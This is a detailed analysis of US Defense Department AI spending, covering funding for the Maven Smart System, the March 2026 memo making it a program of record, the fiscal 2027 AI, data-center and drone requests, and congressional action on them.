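The January strategy required the CDAO to arrange for the newest models to be available within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. It also required officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days, or by early July 2026. A company that restricted military uses of its models would have to accept the new terms or risk losing the Pentagon's business.

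Of the four companies, Google and xAI soon became suppliers to GenAI.mil, while Anthropic entered a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon buys models for GenAI.mil through the July 2025 agreements or through separate contracts, so adding the cost of GenAI.mil to the value of the agreements could count some purchases twice.

### Maven beside the other efforts

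The table compares Maven's budget line with those of the other efforts. "Enacted" means money from the annual appropriations act, and "mandatory plan" means money from the reconciliation law that the Pentagon planned to use in 2026.

| Effort | 2026 amount ($ million) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Maven (Mission Command Applications) | A little over 240 | Planned |
| Alpha-1 | 645.9 | Enacted and mandatory plan |
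| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | 387.2 | Enacted, AI share unknown |
| CDAO demonstration and validation | 14.1 | Enacted and mandatory plan |
| Autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding | 450 | Mandatory plan |
| Cyber Command AI | 250 | Mandatory plan |
| AI ecosystem | 250 | Mandatory plan, probably part of Alpha-1 |
| Audit automation and AI | 200 | Mandatory plan |
| AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems | 145 | Mandatory plan |
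| AI at the test center | 124 | Mandatory plan |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 225.9 | Mandatory plan, research line only |
| DARPA, all research | 4,788.5 | Enacted and mandatory plan, AI share unknown |
| Army AI research lines | 68.2 | Enacted |
| Navy undersea AI research | 29.3 | Enacted |
| Agreements with four AI companies | Up to 200 each | Contract ceilings over several years |
| GenAI.mil | No separate line | None |
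| Other six priority projects | No separate lines | None |

The amounts shouldn't be added together because at least one probably overlaps with another, most of DARPA's total isn't labeled as AI, and the ceilings aren't budgets.

Maven's research funding for 2026 is about two and a half times the combined total for the research lines that the Army and Navy label as AI. The comparison is reasonable because all of these are yearly amounts in research accounts. Maven doesn't necessarily cost more than all of the services' AI research, though, since most of that research is in budget lines with other names.

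Alpha-1 is 14% larger than the JADC2 line. This comparison is also sound, because both are whole budget lines in the Defense-Wide research account and the same book gives the enacted and mandatory amounts for each. Comparing Alpha-1 with Maven's $240 million is less fair, because that sum is for one project within a line and Alpha-1 may contain several projects.

Comparing the mandatory items with Maven requires more caution. The Pentagon has to pay for Maven licenses every year, but it may legally commit the single sum of $450 million for shipbuilding over several years. If the Navy spread that money evenly over three years, that would be $150 million a year, less than Maven's budget. For fiscal 2026 alone, though, the Pentagon planned to use more money for AI in shipbuilding than for Maven.

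Alpha-1 and the shipbuilding item both have larger 2026 amounts than Maven, so these figures don't support a claim that Maven is the Pentagon's largest AI software program. The shipbuilding item is also larger than the $270.1 million that the CDAO is known to have committed to its MSS order. A broad definition of AI software would include even larger programs, such as the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a command-and-control program with $870.9 million in 2026, although some of that may be for equipment and networks.

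The claim could still be true of a single product. Alpha-1 might consist of many small projects, and the shipbuilding money might go to several suppliers. Maven's figure also leaves out the services' MSS licenses and NGA Maven. Including both could put Maven ahead of every other AI software program, but the public figures are not enough to show it.

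## The March 2026 memo and what it changed in Maven's funding

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System (MSS) a program of record by the end of September. Reuters first reported the order on 20 March. Its article, which Free Malaysia Today ran as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, called the decision "a move that locks in long-term use" of Palantir's targeting technology.

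The memo changed who runs MSS and how the Pentagon buys it, and gave MSS a firmer place in the Pentagon's plans. Only Congress can appropriate money, so the memo provided none. The fiscal 2026 defense appropriations act had been law for almost five weeks when Feinberg signed the memo, so he couldn't change that year's appropriation.

### What Feinberg ordered

The four-page memo contains almost two dozen instructions for officials to carry out by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop. Only a few of them affect how the Pentagon pays for MSS.

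One change moved management of MSS from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Feinberg allowed 30 days for the transfer, until about 8 April. The CDAO had already been paying for MSS licenses since the Pentagon split up Project Maven in 2022, while the NGA built the computer-vision models and did other imagery work, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

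Feinberg also told officials to move all MSS contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir. Much of the move had already happened. The CDAO had placed its largest MSS order under that agreement in November 2025, and the main orders under the older contracts were due to expire in March and May 2026. As with the 2024 MSS contract, the Army manages the agreement but doesn't necessarily pay for the orders.

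The memo left the program's long-term home undecided. Feinberg asked Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, for a plan to speed up CJADC2, the effort to link all US forces. Michael was to assess whether CJADC2 needed a single manager for the whole department, and whether to put MSS "under a potential CJADC2 Program Office as its permanent home". The CDAO would run MSS until Feinberg approved a plan. If MSS moved again, its funding could move to another budget line, which would make year-to-year comparisons harder.

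Michael's office could change the deadline for any task that would "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter".

### How the new status affects the money

In fiscal 2026, most of Maven's public funding was in Mission Command Applications, a project inside a larger budget line. A separate line lets Congress easily see how much the Pentagon wants for Maven, which makes the program easier to protect or cut.

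The status also comes with a place in the five-year plan, which matters mostly inside the Pentagon. Once a program is in the plan, its managers start each year with an amount already set aside for it and don't have to find another office with money to spare. DefenseScoop expected MSS to have both a budget line and a place in the plan once the transition was complete. The fiscal 2028 budget is the first that the Pentagon could write entirely after the September deadline.

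The 2027 request, which the Pentagon published in April 2026, included a large increase for MSS. Budget requests take months to prepare, so the memo probably didn't cause the increase. More likely, the memo and the increase both came from an earlier decision to expand the system.

Program-of-record status also pressures the military services to spend their own money. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the real purpose of the status was to get the services to start organizing training and maintenance for MSS. When the services adopt a new system, they work through a standard list that includes doctrine, training, personnel and facilities. Probasco said most of this work doesn't begin until they see that the system is a program of record. She blamed the lack of the status for a shortage of computing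 power and the absence of formal training.

Most of this spending would not appear in Maven's budget line. If the Army pays instructors to teach MSS at its schools, the cost is part of the Army's training budget. Maven's full cost could therefore rise considerably while its budget line stays the same.

Some of this work began before the memo. The Army trained a first group of MSS instructors from 23 to 27 February 2026 and was developing a standard eight-hour course for users, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. The Army expects to combine its separate training efforts into a single plan as it makes Maven an official system of record.

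The Marine Corps had moved even earlier and didn't need program-of-record status to start paying for MSS. In March 2025 it approved the purchase of AI-enabled command software to meet an urgent request from one of its main combat forces, and in August it bought a license for unlimited MSS access on the military's secret-level network, according to its *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*. The August license is probably the service-wide one it announced in September.

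The move from the NGA could also make Maven's public budget grow faster than its real cost. The NGA's funding is classified, so if the CDAO now pays for system administration and support that the NGA used to provide, those costs could appear in a public budget line for the first time. Part of any increase after fiscal 2026 may therefore be existing spending moved from another budget. The same would be true if the CDAO took over licenses that the services had been buying.

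### Does the memo "lock in" Maven's funding?

The memo does not guarantee Palantir an income. Feinberg wrote that the new status would provide "stable, long-term funding", while Reuters applied the phrase "locks in" to the use of Palantir's technology.

Congress can still decline to fund a program of record in any year, whatever the five-year plan projects. A future deputy secretary could also withdraw the status Feinberg granted Maven.

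Maven's budget shows how uncertain annual funding can be. The larger budget line that includes Maven lost 29% of its annual funding in fiscal 2026, even as demand for MSS was growing quickly. Reconciliation money more than made up for the loss, but Congress has no obligation to provide it again.

A stopgap funding law from Congress could also delay a new budget line for MSS. One such law, which Demarest reported on in 2022, held up an earlier transfer of parts of Maven.

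The phrase is more accurate about use. MSS had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, some of whom must use it. From 7 July, all Marine units had to report their operations through a tool inside MSS, which replaced a manual process, according to C4ISRNet's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026). The Marine Corps can't easily stop paying for software its units need for required reports.

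This dependence makes a large cut politically unlikely, because Congress would be taking away a system that commanders use in combat. But the dependence comes from how widely the military has adopted MSS, and it would largely exist without the memo.

### Stability and accountability

Feinberg argued that MSS needed "stable funding and resourcing" for sustained development, and that the status would bring rigorous testing and make clear who was responsible for the system's performance. Manson (2026) reported in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven* that the Pentagon also expected to extend access quickly to more regional headquarters and networks.

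A spokesperson for Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, also told DefenseScoop that the status would provide long-term stability and dedicated resources, and that the command expected no disruption to its operations. Transportation Command said it had no concerns either, but described MSS as only one of several tools it uses.

These answers are weaker evidence than they appear because DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands, and the other nine didn't say whether the transition might cause problems. Central Command, which was running the campaign against Iran and had the most to lose from an interruption, referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security.

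A former senior defense official doubted that such a fast transition would be safe and suspected "a lot of flaws" in its security, but gave no specific example. Feinberg's promise of better testing is a reasonable reply, but the Pentagon hasn't published test results that would show whether the concern was justified.

### Dependence on Palantir

The same former official was more worried about what MSS might become. The official considered software that gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield fundamentally different from software they use to command their forces. If MSS moved into a CJADC2 office and Palantir made it the platform on which all other command software depended, "that would lock them in for a decade," the official told DefenseScoop.

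Palantir would presumably reply that MSS is open to other companies. CSIS describes examples Palantir published in March 2026 of MSS taking in detections from another company's AI system and from drone sensors. The Pentagon also pays outside vendors to write applications for MSS. But an application that runs only on MSS makes the Pentagon more dependent on MSS, even if Palantir didn't write it. The Army agreement is a better protection against this dependence, because the Army can stop ordering if a competitor offers a better deal.

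The official still supported Feinberg's proposals, saying that a single manager for CJADC2 would give the effort priority and the accountability that "seems to have been missing". The official saw the danger in how the Pentagon carried out the plan.

The Pentagon replaced one supplier inside Maven in 2026. Anthropic's Claude powered MSS's language-model features when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk on 27 February, after a dispute over limits on Claude's use. Claude was still part of MSS in late March, while the military was using the system against Iran, according to Manson. The deadline for removing Anthropic's software moved from late August to about the end of September, according to Breaking Defense (2026), but Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that Maven had switched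 "months ago". The replacement therefore doesn't seem to have delayed the program-of-record transition. The Pentagon hasn't published the cost of the replacement, which probably included staff time as well as engineering, since Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* expected retraining users to take much longer than changing the software. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic requested a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it.

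Replacing Palantir would be much harder than replacing the language model, which is one component of Palantir's software. Changing the model leaves the map, the data connections and the workflows in place. Central Command's version of MSS alone drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. A new supplier would have to reconnect them all and rebuild the procedures staff have learned, and the Pentagon would probably have to pay for both systems in the meantime.

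### Was the new status necessary?

Probasco saw the bureaucratic logic of the decision but didn't think program-of-record status was strictly necessary. She said MSS had spread because people liked it and because it had "very little structure". She doubted that it would have grown as fast if it had become a program of record earlier, and she worried that the change might "squash the innovation" that made it popular.

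Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's own chief, has made a similar criticism of traditional programs of record. In May 2026 he told a House subcommittee that they are "built for scale – but they are not built for speed" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*), and recalled that before Project Maven they had too often delivered technology that was already obsolete. His office set up its seven "Pace-Setting Projects" as a faster alternative, borrowing from Project Maven's methods, yet in the same statement he described making MSS a program of record.

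Stanley's position may be consistent, because MSS has passed the stage where a small team tries out ideas with a few units. He wants to extend this kind of AI to more than three million people across the department, and support, training and computing power matter more at that size. The number of users about doubled during 2026, so the memo didn't stop the growth. But that growth is weak evidence about Probasco's worry, because the war with Iran was driving demand and the formal status was not due until September. A better test will be how quickly new features reach users from 2027 on.

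### Political ties and secrecy

Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight had expected the decision, given how quickly MSS and its contracts had grown. But she told DefenseScoop that people should look closely at the ties between technology executives and the Trump administration. She pointed out that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, is very close to the vice president.

Burger didn't present evidence that these ties influenced Feinberg. The growing use of MSS is enough to explain why the Pentagon would want to give it a regular budget, and the Marine Corps, for example, had its own operational reasons for buying it. Still, the Pentagon asked only Palantir to bid for the 2024 contract, so there were no other bids to show whether another company would have offered better terms.

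The Pentagon's silence makes this kind of suspicion harder to answer. The department declined to tell DefenseScoop whether MSS would become the centerpiece of CJADC2, and Palantir referred questions about Maven back to the Pentagon. The former senior official found the security argument unconvincing because Hegseth was regularly posting videos of strikes on Iran. Some details of how MSS works in wartime need protection, but it is hard to see why information about which office manages its budget would.

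### What was complete by the end of September 2026

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that MSS became a program of record by 30 September. Officials may have finished the paperwork without saying so.

| Task | Deadline | Public evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Move oversight from the NGA to the CDAO | About 8 April | The CDAO had an MSS program director by August |
| Move MSS contracts to the Army agreement | End of September | The largest order was already there; the status of the rest is unclear |
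| Make MSS a program of record | End of September | No announcement found |
| Decide on a CJADC2 program office | Depended on Michael's plan | The Pentagon was still considering its options in August |

By early August the CDAO had appointed Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, a former intelligence commander with a special operations background, as program director for MSS. A Pentagon official said the department was continuing "to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). With less than two months until the deadline, the Pentagon had apparently not settled on the program's final form.

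One of the options was an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would combine MSS with another CDAO project, Edge Data Mesh, in a new platform and a new program of record. If the Pentagon chose this option, a separate budget line for MSS might not last long, and Maven's cost would again be part of a larger total, much as it was in fiscal 2026.

The practical changes are easier to confirm than the administrative ones. In September, Stanley said MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military had used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Switching those systems off could offset part of Maven's cost, but the number is vague, and the available accounts of his remarks don't name the systems or give any savings. In March, he had given a similar number, saying commanders used to consult eight or nine systems separately, so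 he may have been counting screens that users no longer need to open rather than programs that the Pentagon has stopped funding.

MSS was also taking on work beyond the battlefield. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data among its new uses. Each new use could raise engineering and cloud computing costs and make Maven's budget a less precise measure of what the Pentagon spends on AI for targeting and command.

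The Marine Corps expanded its licensing again on 1 October, the first day of fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* page. The services were evidently still buying their own access after the September deadline, so a central program of record had not brought all of Maven's costs into one budget.

Feinberg had promised clear lines of accountability in March, but by late November it was less clear who was responsible for the program. An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury was no longer the program director and that several other senior positions were empty. Pentagon spokespersons wouldn't confirm her role or name a successor. The CDAO, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had removed all its leaders from its website except Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, said reorganizations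 were normal but that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail".

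## The 2027 request for AI, autonomy and Maven

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request gives separate totals for AI and autonomy, which the 2026 request did not. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), published in April, lists $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2 (the plan to link all US forces) and $54.0 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems".

Only the $54.0 billion autonomy request is comparable to the 2026 figure of $13.4 billion, because the Pentagon describes both in the same words. It is about four times as large, but $39.2 billion of it is multi-year money for an initiative called Drone Dominance. The other $14.8 billion is only 10% more than the whole 2026 request.

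Adding the AI and autonomy totals to get $112.5 billion could count some money twice. The AI total includes money for building AI into "platforms", some of which could be drones, and the overview doesn't explain how the Pentagon would count an AI system inside a drone.

### What the $58.5 billion covers

| Part | Requested ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal" of data centers and chips | 46.0 | 78.6% |
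| Applying AI in platforms, systems and workflows | 6.8 | 11.6% |
| MSS and the Joint Fires Network | 2.3 | 3.9% |
| AI research and development | 2.2 | 3.8% |
| Not explained by the parts | 1.2 | 2.1% |

Rounding could account for at most $250 million of the last row. The rest is presumably for work the overview doesn't name, since it introduces its list with "including".

The 2027 total is a better basis for calculating Maven's share than any figure published for 2026, because the Pentagon explicitly includes MSS in it. MSS and the Joint Fires Network, which passes targets to the weapons of all the services, together make up 3.9% of the total. But the Arsenal is a multi-year investment, while the money for MSS is for a single year. Without the Arsenal, the total is $12.5 billion and their share is about 18%. If, hypothetically, the Pentagon spent the Arsenal money evenly over five years,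 their share of one year's spending would be about 11%.

The $58.5 billion isn't comparable to the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in fiscal 2025. Most of the new total is for buildings and computers that the Pentagon plans to use for years, and it also includes CJADC2, some of which may be ordinary communications work.

Despite the large AI total, the 2027 request includes no money for the Army's three research lines for AI and machine learning, which had $68.2 million in 2026, according to the Department of War's book of research lines. The Army may have moved the work to lines with other names.

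Alpha-1, the CDAO's other large AI line, would grow from $645.9 million to $1,469.8 million. The 2027 figure includes $500 million in mandatory money, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns to the "Pace-Setting Projects" in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy. It would support AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. This is the clearest sign so far of where the Pentagon would budget for the projects.

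Another $2.4 billion in mandatory money is for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and the details are classified. It would go to a research line called Multi-Domain Joint Operations, which had $3.3 million in 2026. The overview doesn't show whether the $58.5 billion includes this money. If it does, at least one of the named parts must contain some of the money, because the unexplained remainder is less than $2.4 billion.

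### The AI Arsenal

The request divides the Arsenal's $46.0 billion among three budget entries. The Office of the Secretary would receive $29.5 billion for purchases. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, would receive $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance and $4.2 billion for purchases.

The $29.5 billion would pay for data centers at several sites, according to the Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026). The centers would be secure enough for highly classified intelligence and would house AI supercomputers and graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models.

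The Pentagon says it now buys these chips in scattered clusters as separate needs arise, which it considers inefficient and too expensive to continue. It argues that planning the purchases together through the Arsenal would avoid duplication and give the government more bargaining power. The mandatory overview also mentions regional computing centers next to combatant commands, inside and outside the continental United States, and container-sized units for use in the field.

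Some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and operate. The $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance could fund these facilities, since that account often pays for services, but the budget documents don't confirm it.

The justification book has very little detail for a $29.5 billion purchase. It doesn't give the number of data centers or chips, or a price for either, though it does give a quantity and a unit price for a $37.1 million purchase connected with F-35 spare parts. Congress would have a hard time judging from this document whether the request is too large or too small.

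The Arsenal could also lower Maven's apparent cost. If the Pentagon moved some of the cloud computing for MSS to its own data centers, part of the cost of running MSS would move to the Arsenal's budget. The request includes no stated plan to do this.

### Maven's planned funding through 2031

DefenseScoop gives these amounts for Mission Command Applications, the program that pays for MSS:

| Fiscal year | Amount | Kind of figure |
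|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million | Planned |
| 2026 | More than $240 million | Planned |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion | Requested |
| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion each year | Projected |

The program would grow about eightfold in 2027 and then stay slightly below that level. The later amounts are only projections, and the Pentagon's earlier projection for the JADC2 line in 2026 was far too low.

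More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would widen access to MSS under the Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative. The Pentagon has disclosed little about the initiative, and a spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop more. The budget documents describe a goal of bringing command-and-control software together on "a single pane of glass", meaning commanders would work from one screen instead of several.

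Another $60 million is for a Virtual Joint Operations Center, a browser-based command center meant for troops in the field whose connections are too poor for the full version of MSS. These two items leave roughly $440 million for the rest of the program, almost twice the program's entire 2026 budget.

The documents attribute the increase to the change from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record. They also repeat the March memo's promises of rigorous testing and clear accountability.

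Some of the increase may be existing spending moved from the military services and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. But such transfers are unlikely to explain most of an increase of almost $1.8 billion, since the services' known license orders came to only $70.7 million by September 2025.

The research book lists $2,109.9 million for the JADC2 line that contains Maven's program, up from $568.6 million in 2026. More than $2 billion of that would go to Mission Command Applications, leaving less than $110 million for the line's other projects. Those projects had almost $330 million in 2026, so the Pentagon plans either to cut that work or to pay for it elsewhere.

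The JADC2 line would also overtake Alpha-1, with a 2027 request that is 44% larger.

The $1.5 billion requested for wider access for one year exceeds the original MSS contract's five-year ceiling of $1.275 billion, so the Pentagon could not order it all under that contract. Analysts at the investment firm William Blair expected Maven's funding to go through the Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir, according to isstracker.pl's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system*. They also wrote that the 2027 request was the first to present Maven as a core budget priority.

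Even the Army agreement's ceiling could become too low. Maven's budget amounts for 2027 to 2031 total more than $9.6 billion, and the agreement also has to cover Palantir's other commercial products. Palantir would not receive all of Maven's budget, but if it received most of it, the Army might have to raise the ceiling well before the agreement ends.

### Is the $2.3 billion for one year or five?

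The budget books show that the $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network is for fiscal 2027 alone, although some reports described it as money for the next five years.

For 2027, the research book lists $2,109.9 million for the JADC2 line and $35.0 million for a Joint Fires Network line. The total of $2,144.9 million is about $155 million short of $2.3 billion. The rest could be in the military services' budgets, which held most of the network's identifiable research money in 2026, or in purchasing accounts.

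The later projections also indicate that the $2.3 billion is not a five-year total. Spread over five years, it would be $460 million a year, about three-quarters less than the more than $1.9 billion a year the Pentagon plans for Maven's program alone.

The isstracker.pl headline is also slightly wrong to describe the whole $2.3 billion as Maven funding. Mission Command Applications accounts for about nine-tenths of it, or about 3.5% of the $58.5 billion for AI and CJADC2.

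### Three drone figures close to $54 billion

The request contains three sums that are easy to confuse because they differ by only $1 billion.

| Sum | What it is | How it is made up |
|---|---|---|
| $54.0 billion | All autonomous and remotely operated systems | $39.2 billion from Drone Dominance and $14.8 billion from other programs |
| $53.6 billion | The Drone Dominance initiative | The same $39.2 billion and $14.4 billion for defenses against drones |
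| $54.6 billion | The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget line | All of Drone Dominance and $1.0 billion in annual money |

The three figures add up to $162.2 billion, but that sum counts the same $39.2 billion three times. Counting each part once gives $68.4 billion, or $69.4 billion if the autonomy total does not already include the group's annual money.

Outside Drone Dominance, the Pentagon also wants $6.2 billion for defenses against drones, which brings the total for counter-drone defenses to $20.6 billion. Autonomy and counter-drone defenses together come to $74.6 billion, which is probably the source of the $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's headline about the request.

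Of the three figures, only the autonomy total is comparable to the $13.4 billion for 2026. The Drone Dominance figure includes defenses against drones, which the Pentagon appears to have counted separately in 2026. The third figure is for one office's budget line, which had $225.9 million in 2026. Comparing those two amounts would suggest that drone spending had grown about 240-fold.

That line would make up almost a sixth of the Pentagon's entire 2027 research request. Much of the money isn't for research in the ordinary sense, as the mandatory overview's breakdown shows:

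| Drone Dominance part | Requested ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems and encouraging production | 16.9 |
| Defenses against drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 |
| Software and controls for systems that work together | 4.5 |
| Personnel, training and support | 4.3 |

The logistics money would pay for leased sites, thousands of modular container platforms, and commercial transport to move equipment without military ships or aircraft. The software part is 11% of the $39.2 billion that counts toward autonomy, compared with 9% for software and other shared technology in the 2026 autonomy request. The categories don't match exactly, but most of the money in both years was for something other than AI software.

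### How much depends on a new law

The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion in total, 44% more than in 2026. About a quarter, $350 billion, is mandatory funding that the overview assumes Congress will provide in another reconciliation law. The July 2025 reconciliation law does not cover it.

AI and drones depend on the new law far more than the rest of the budget does.

| Request | Total ($ billion) | Needs the new law | Remainder |
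|---|---|---|---|
| AI and CJADC2 | 58.5 | At least 46.0 | At most 12.5 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | At least 39.2 | At most 14.8 |
| Defenses against drones | 20.6 | At least 14.4 | At most 6.2 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 54.6 | 53.6 | 1.0 |
| JADC2 line, including Maven | 2.1 | None | 2.1 |

Maven's 2027 funding is much safer than the Arsenal's. In 2026 almost half of the JADC2 line came from the reconciliation law, but the 2027 request for it consists entirely of annual appropriations. Congress could reject the whole mandatory request and still fund Maven in full. Maven's share of the AI total would then rise from about 4% to about 18% with no change in its budget.

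In April, Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave reporters two reasons for requesting mandatory funds: the money was for things that were "kind of a one-time plus up", and it gave the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

The first reason applies more to the Arsenal's buildings than to its contents. AI chips become outdated within several years, and data centers need electricity, staff and repairs for as long as they operate. If the Arsenal is built, the Pentagon will probably need funding every year to keep it useful.

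These sums are a poor guide to spending in 2027 for the second reason Hurst gave. The Pentagon could receive $46.0 billion for the Arsenal in one law but sign the contracts over several years, so even an enacted amount would not show what it spent on AI in the first year.

### What Congress had done by September 2026

Congress had passed neither a defense authorization act nor a defense appropriations act for fiscal 2027 by 3 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three bills had made progress:

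- The House passed its authorization bill on 22 July.
- The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version, which it reported on 15 June.
- The House Appropriations Committee reported its defense spending bill on 26 June.

All three bills would give the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group the $1.0 billion in annual money the Pentagon requested. None includes money for the AI Arsenal, because the Pentagon didn't request any annual money for it. The bills therefore neither reject the AI Arsenal nor approve the other $53.6 billion requested for the group.

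The Research Service puts the Arsenal at $29.5 billion, excluding both sums for the Defense Information Systems Agency. Its figure is $16.5 billion lower than the one in the Pentagon's overview, a difference that readers could mistake for a cut.

The same table covers three administration initiatives: the autonomous warfare group, the Arsenal and the Golden Dome missile defense program. It doesn't include Maven, so the agreement on the group's annual funding doesn't show how the committees would treat the much larger request for Maven.

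The bills disagree more about particular uncrewed systems. The table shows annual money only, in billions of dollars.

| System | Requested | House authorization | Senate committee authorization | House committee appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicles | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Surface vessels | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

The Senate committee would authorize almost twice the amount requested for surface vessels, while the House appropriators would provide about a quarter less than requested. The appropriators would also add money for the Gray Eagle drone, as Congress did in 2026.

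### Objections to the request

The main objection in Congress was to how the Pentagon wanted to receive the money. At an April hearing on the Air Force budget, Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill, said he would put priority needs "either in the base budget or in the supplemental". Other members questioned how much mandatory money particular programs would receive. Some members supported using reconciliation for defense again.

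Calvert's committee also has an institutional reason to prefer annual appropriations. In reconciliation, the armed services committees write the defense provisions, so the appropriators lose much of their usual control. The 2025 law funded programs without the explanatory statement that normally ties each amount to a budget line. If Congress funded the Arsenal the same way, the Pentagon would have wide discretion over $46.0 billion that it has explained in only a few published paragraphs.

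The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would limit both the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's funds and the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier authorization acts required. The bill would still authorize the group's full annual request, so the committee seems to be pressing for the reports rather than opposing the drone program.

The cost of the war with Iran further complicated the 2027 request. In June the White House asked Congress for additional fiscal 2026 money for the war and other priorities. Pentagon officials had said such a request might include weapons already in the 2027 budget, in which case they might revise the 2027 request.

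Delay is a more immediate risk to Maven than these objections. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. A continuing resolution would keep the JADC2 line at roughly its 2026 annual funding of $293.6 million, 14% of the 2027 request. Unless Congress made an exception, the Pentagon could not begin most of Maven's planned expansion, even if every committee supported it.
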